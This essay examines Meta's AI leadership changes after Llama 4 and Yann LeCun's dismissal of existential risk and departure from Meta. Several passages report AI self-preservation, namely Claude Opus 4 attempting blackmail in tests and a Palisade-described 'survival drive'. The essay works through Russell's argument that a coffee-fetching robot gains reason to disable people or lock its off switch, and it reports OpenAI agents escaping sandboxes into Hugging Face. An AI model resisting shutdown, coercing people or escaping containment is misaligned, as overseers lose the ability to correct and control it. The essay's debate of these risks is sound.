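Zuckerberg was less happy in private. On the podcast *Cheeky Pint* in October 2026, he and Alexandr Wang, who by then ran Meta's AI work, described how they had come to work together. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg began seeking advice in April 2025, shortly after the release. He sent a WhatsApp message to Wang, then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, and they talked for about 44 minutes. Two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position.

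Zuckerberg's two main lessons from Llama 4 were that a small group of exceptional researchers was worth more than a large organisation, and that Meta had to be willing to start again. He said on the podcast that Meta was "not happy with the trajectory" it was on with Llama 4, and that he had been prepared to rebuild the team. *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) calls the result "a complete talent reboot".

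Al-Dahle's job shrank before Wang arrived. On 27 May 2025 Chris Cox, the chief product officer, split Meta's generative AI organisation in two. Connor Hayes took over from Al-Dahle the products he had been hired to build Llama into, including the Meta AI assistant. Al-Dahle kept Llama but now shared control of it with Amir Frenkel, as joint heads of AGI Foundations, which also kept the work on reasoning, multimedia and voice. In a memo seen by Axios, Cox said the aim was to give each group "more ownership". Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* reported that no executives were leaving.

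The new arrangement lasted about a month. In June Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake in Scale AI, and Wang joined Meta. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), which took in "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams", in *Mark Zuckerberg's memo explaining what Alexandr Wang will be running at Meta*. Wang became chief AI officer and led MSL with Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub. Fortune (2025) reported that the memo named 11 researchers hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, amid rumours of offers worth $100 million.

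MSL also included a new laboratory, known internally as TBD, to develop the next generation of models, so AGI Foundations had lost its most important future work as well as its independence. Heath wrote in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab* that when he visited that September, Wang, Friedman and a couple of dozen researchers were working beside Zuckerberg's desk, in an area that required special access. The team closely resembled the small, select group that Wang had recommended.

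### Who took the blame?

Wang reorganised the teams again in August. Al-Dahle did not get a team to lead, according to *Zuckerberg's AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*. Cox lost oversight of generative AI because Wang reported directly to Zuckerberg, though Meta said Cox remained "heavily involved" in its wider AI work. LeCun kept his title but now reported to Wang. Al-Dahle left in January 2026 to become Airbnb's chief technology officer.

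LeCun told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg had been "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". He said Zuckerberg then "sidelined the entire GenAI organisation", and that many people had left or would leave. The leadership changes fit this description. In less than five months, Al-Dahle went from running GenAI to co-leading half of it to having no leadership role, and the executive above him also lost responsibility for the area.

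But Meta did not publicly blame Al-Dahle, or say who had decided to advertise the experimental version's score. As head of GenAI, he was responsible for the model, and he had repeated the 1417 score himself. That does not show that he chose the version or understood how misleading the comparison would be.

The benchmark dispute may also have mattered less than LeCun suggested. On the podcast, Zuckerberg talked about where Llama was heading and his need for better researchers, though this explanation also let him avoid discussing the test results. Bosworth gave a similar account in July 2026, telling Big Technology that Zuckerberg had gone into "founder mode" and concentrated on getting computing power and talent. An executive could have lost his job over an embarrassing leaderboard score, but it would hardly have persuaded Zuckerberg to spend $14.3 billion and recruit a new team. He more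 likely did so because the models were weak, with Behemoth unfinished and no reasoning model ready.

Replacing Llama 4 took time and much more money. Zuckerberg recalled discussing a commitment of $100 billion or $200 billion at the end of 2025, before he had seen the new models. Wang said Susan Li, the chief financial officer, had repeatedly warned him the model "has to work". In October 2026, 18 months after Llama 4, Meta released Muse Wonder, the first of the new laboratory's models that the company describes as frontier-class.

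## Why did LeCun dismiss existential risk, and why did he leave Meta?

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn of existential risk, the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. LeCun calls an AI takeover science fiction. He argues that intelligence does not create a desire to dominate, that designers can give machines safe objectives, that progress will be gradual enough for people to correct mistakes, and that LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence. His opinion of LLMs also put him at odds with Meta, which was spending billions on them.

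### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American essay published on 26 September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They thought the confusion came from our history as primates, whose intelligence helped them win status and reproduce. Orangutans are also highly intelligent, but they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. Natural selection also gave animals a survival instinct. AI systems did not evolve that way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. LeCun and Zador did worry about AI weapons, lost jobs and failures in life-critical systems, and they thought talk of a robot takeover distracted people from these dangers.

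When LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks, objected in the comments. He argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, whether or not it has instincts. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio* reproduces the exchange.

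His example was a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose the reward is 1, and there is a probability p that somebody will switch the robot off before it gets back. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it does nothing about this, and 1 if it disables that person first. However small p is, disabling the person gives a higher expected reward, even though nobody gave the robot a desire for power.

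Zador replied that attacking people would be risky for the robot, and that a robot powerful enough to ignore the risk could simply put a barrier around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid. LeCun thought such subgoals were much weaker than built-in drives, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate too. The orangutan example shows that an intelligent creature need not seek power, but it is little evidence about a machine with an ambitious goal. Russell's argument was stronger because it never relied on machines having human instincts.

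Some LLMs have since resisted replacement in tests, behaving as if they wanted to survive even though they did not evolve. VICE reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer, and researchers at Palisade have described a "survival drive" in AI systems that still have tasks to complete. The models may have been imitating the people whose writing they learned from, rather than working out that survival would help them.

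### Can designers build in the brakes?

LeCun's main answer to Russell was that nobody competent would build such a robot, any more than they would build a car without brakes. Designers could put safeguards into a machine's objective and keep a way of adding more if it misbehaved. The robot would also have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. If all this failed, people could build a second machine solely to disable the first, and LeCun thought the specialised machine would always win given similar computing power.

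In the coffee example, designers can stop the robot from disabling people by adding a penalty, k, for harming a person. Disabling somebody then gives an expected reward of 1 − k, which beats 1 − p only if k is smaller than p, so a penalty of 1 or more always prevents it. But locking the off switch harms nobody and still gives an expected reward of 1. The designers would need another penalty for that, and for every other way the robot might find to stay on. Adding penalties later could be difficult, because a robot that expects a new penalty to reduce its reward has a reason to stop people from adding it.

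Russell said that developers were already giving machines the wrong objectives, such as maximising clicks on social media. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point. Facebook corrected its objective, as LeCun said designers would, but only after using the wrong one on an enormous number of people.

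Bengio, trying to mediate, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of getting machines' objectives right, while Russell was not. Bengio also worried that one greedy or careless person could release a dangerous system. LeCun disagreed that the risk of building an existential threat by accident was high, and said somebody would have to design one explicitly.

He has since described his safeguards in more detail. A future system would predict the results of an action and check them against safety constraints before acting. In 2023 he admitted that nobody had built such a system, so he did not know if it would work. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that the problem was difficult but engineers could solve it, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026). This is a real safety proposal, and such a system might well be easier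 to check than an LLM. However, the machine in Russell's example also searches for the best way to achieve an objective, so the designers of LeCun's system would still have to get the constraints right.

### Will there be time to correct mistakes?

On 22 June 2023, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute debated Bengio and the MIT professor Max Tegmark in Toronto on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience agreed with the motion, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*.

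Before the debate, LeCun told The Hub that AI safety was "just another engineering problem". Nobody could have made turbojets safe in 1930, he said, because nobody had invented them yet. He expected developers to start with systems much less intelligent than people and run them in a sandbox, a closed environment that isolates a program from other computers. They could switch these systems off and gradually make them smarter. If AI turned out to be too dangerous, he said, people would stop, as they had with nuclear-powered cars. In the debate he said, "If it’s dangerous, we won’t build it," according to *Can Humanity Survive AI*.

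Hinton had recently begun to expect human-level AI sooner. LeCun said Hinton used to expect it in 50 or 100 years and now thought it might take 20. About three weeks before the debate, Hinton signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). LeCun had not signed it on the day it appeared, according to Slashdot. In a paper that October, Hinton and Bengio, its first authors, warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

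Tegmark replied to LeCun that people could lose control without any sudden leap. Companies that let AI make their decisions would outcompete those that did not, and armies and governments would face the same pressure. Gradual progress would give people more chances to notice this, but no single company could safely stop. Engineers also made jets safe partly by studying crashes, but people could not learn from failure this way after a permanent loss of control.

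LeCun's claim that people will not build dangerous AI looks weak in 2026. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both warned that AI could become uncontrollable. Both companies are still building it. LeCun thinks they are wrong about the danger, but their continued work is evidence that people will build something they believe could be catastrophic.

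### Are language models a dead end?

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun said he had no doubt that machines would eventually match humans in every domain, but he doesn't think those machines will be LLMs.

One reason is that the physical world is harder to predict than text. There is a limited number of words, so an LLM can give each one a probability of coming next. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible frame of a video, most of whose details are unpredictable. LeCun also says that LLMs lack a world model, which would predict how their surroundings will change:

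s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

Here s(t) is the state of the world at time t, a(t) is a possible action, and f is the model. A machine with a good f could compare the likely results of many plans and choose the one that best achieved its goal, even in a new situation. A pure LLM produces one word after another without this kind of search. Developers compensate by training LLMs on experts' answers, but they can't anticipate every question.

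LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Its encoder learns to reduce a video to an abstract summary that leaves out unpredictable details, while another part learns to predict how the summary will change. The main difficulty is that the encoder can make prediction trivial by producing the same summary for everything.

Mathematics has been the hardest test of his view. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed the proof. Earlier that year LeCun had described LLMs as a way of spreading knowledge rather than generating it, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, though he called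 them superhuman at translation and some coding. By October he was making an exception for mathematics and software, but he said in Seoul that in other fields AI only reproduced what people already knew.

LeCun can partly explain these successes. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can train a model on its own attempts without a person marking each one. He also says that systems which generate many answers and pick the best are no longer pure LLMs. By that definition, he could be right about pure LLMs but wrong about what companies can build with them. In 2023 he bet that LLMs which write one word at a time would disappear by June 2028, but so far they remain at the centre of the industry.

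Robots are better evidence for LeCun's view. He said in Seoul that no robot could do what a 10-year-old can do without training, and that there were still no fully autonomous cars, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, quotes him as saying that understanding language "turns out to be easy" by comparison. LeCun's standard is how a robot copes with new tasks, so a robot that does well at a particular factory job does not refute him. But AI can do a lot of harm through computers alone, and AI research consists largely of mathematics and programming, so systems based on LLMs might help to invent whatever LeCun thinks they lack.

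LeCun's case against existential risk depends heavily on his prediction that scaling up LLMs will not produce human-level intelligence. He told The Hub that if it did, the resulting systems would be "intrinsically unsafe". He said he was not worried because he had a solution, his untested design for a more controllable kind of AI.

### Rogue agents and "zero concerns"

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that can act on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio saw this as a sign that humanity was "losing control". In 2019 he had thought it reasonable to expect that researchers would give AI the right objectives. Now, in The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he wanted international controls like those on nuclear weapons and named the destruction of humanity as the extreme case.

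LeCun told Forlini (2026) that he had "zero concerns" about the agents. The interview appeared in Fortune on 1 October as *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The phrase refers to extinction in the headline, and LeCun did say that extinction did not worry him "at all". He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes and said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do." He also called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded", and accused many people in AI safety of pushing the agenda of effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has long focused on the risks of AI.

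He repeated much of this in Seoul on 12 October. He said developing AI would be safer than building jets if proper safety standards were in place. He attributed recent attacks on South Korean financial companies to poor security expertise and faulty sandboxes. Reports differ on what he said about how well developers can control today's models. 박 reports that he said fine-tuning, a form of extra training, can stop LLMs from giving dangerous answers, while 金融界 reports that he thought fine-tuning alone could hardly constrain them fully. He probably meant that fine-tuning helps but is unreliable.

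LeCun may well be right that a better sandbox would have stopped the agents. But his 2023 plan for developing AI safely included sandboxes, and one of the world's leading AI companies had failed to build a secure one. This failure counts against his safety argument, which assumes that designers will be competent. Agents that cause harm while doing what somebody asked are also close to what Russell warned him about in 2019.

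### Did his views shape Meta's decisions?

LeCun had most influence on the release of Llama 2. According to French Tech Journal, Meta's leaders debated every week whether to publish the model's weights. LeCun and Andrew Bosworth argued strongly for it, and Mark Zuckerberg eventually agreed.

In interviews in 2026, LeCun argued for openness partly because researchers make faster progress when others can test and improve their work. He thinks it is arrogant to believe that only a few people can be trusted with AI, and he compares restrictions on it to the Catholic Church's resistance to the printing press. He also expects AI assistants to supply most of the information people receive, so he thinks democracies will need many assistants with different biases. These reasons don't depend on his dismissal of extinction risk, but that dismissal removed a serious objection to releasing model weights,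 which Meta cannot take back once people have downloaded them. OODA Loop contrasts Meta in 2023 with rivals that were warning about extreme risks and closing their models.

Still, LeCun was one of at least two senior people on the winning side, and Zuckerberg made the decision. Meta later became much less open, although LeCun had not changed his mind, and it kept building LLMs against his advice. He seems to have influenced Meta when its leaders already had other reasons to agree with him.

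Alexandr Wang, the head of MSL, now takes almost the opposite view of the danger from LeCun. On 22 November 2026, after the Riemann proof, he wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that AI would be intelligent enough to automate all AI research. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems keep building better ones. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, reports that Wang later said this path was not inevitable. He gave two examples of restraint: Meta's delay of its Muse model by several months and Zuckerberg's call to use most computing power for customers. Meta had invested heavily in LLMs when LeCun, who thought extinction was a fantasy, was its chief AI scientist, and under Wang it still expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI.

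### Why he left

By August 2025 LeCun was reporting to Wang. He later told the Financial Times that Wang learned quickly but had no research experience, and that nobody should tell a researcher like him what to do. According to The Decoder, he called Meta's new recruits "completely LLM-pilled". He suspected that many people at the company, perhaps including Wang, wanted him to stop publicly saying that LLMs were a dead end.

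LeCun gave a fuller account of why he left at the VivaTech conference in Paris in 2026. He said that Zuckerberg and Bosworth supported FAIR's world-model research, and that Joelle Pineau led it until she left Meta. Then, he said, FAIR got drawn into the short-term goals of MSL's TBD Lab. There was also talk of limiting what researchers could publish. This mattered a great deal to LeCun, who says unpublished work is not research, because researchers can fool themselves when nobody outside checks their results.

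In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs at MSL, and some of FAIR's senior directors lost theirs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann Lecun exits company* (2025). On 19 November LeCun told colleagues in a memo that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* mentions other reported reasons for his departure, including trouble getting money for basic research. He had also criticised the Trump administration, while Zuckerberg supported some of its economic policies.

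Meta's side is less clear, and most of what is known about the conflict comes from LeCun or unnamed insiders. A person familiar with Meta's plans told Bloomberg that the company intended to work with LeCun's start-up (*Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup*, 2025), but that does not explain why he was leaving. At the time, LeCun thanked Zuckerberg and other executives and said an independent company could use the research in industries outside Meta's business. He still says there is no bitterness.

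His view of LLMs was probably the main reason he left, but it does not explain the timing. He had stayed at Meta for years while other people there built Llama. In 2025 he lost much of what had made that bearable, as FAIR became less independent and Meta put him under a manager committed to LLMs. He might have objected to Wang and the limits on publication even if he had believed in LLMs, but he would then have had more reason to stay, because Meta was putting its money into them. No report suggests that his opinion of existential risk contributed to his departure.

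### AMI Labs

LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, his new company in Paris. Its chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who founded the health-technology company Nabla. According to *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025), in December 2025 they were seeking €500 million at a valuation of about $3.5 billion, and Meta was not going to invest. The company later raised a reported $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

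AMI Labs is using JEPA to build world models for industry, and Nabla will get early access for health care. When LeCun left Meta, he expected early versions within a year and full-scale systems a few years later. In October 2026 the technology was still in development, and it was unclear whether it could plan reliably in complicated real-world settings.
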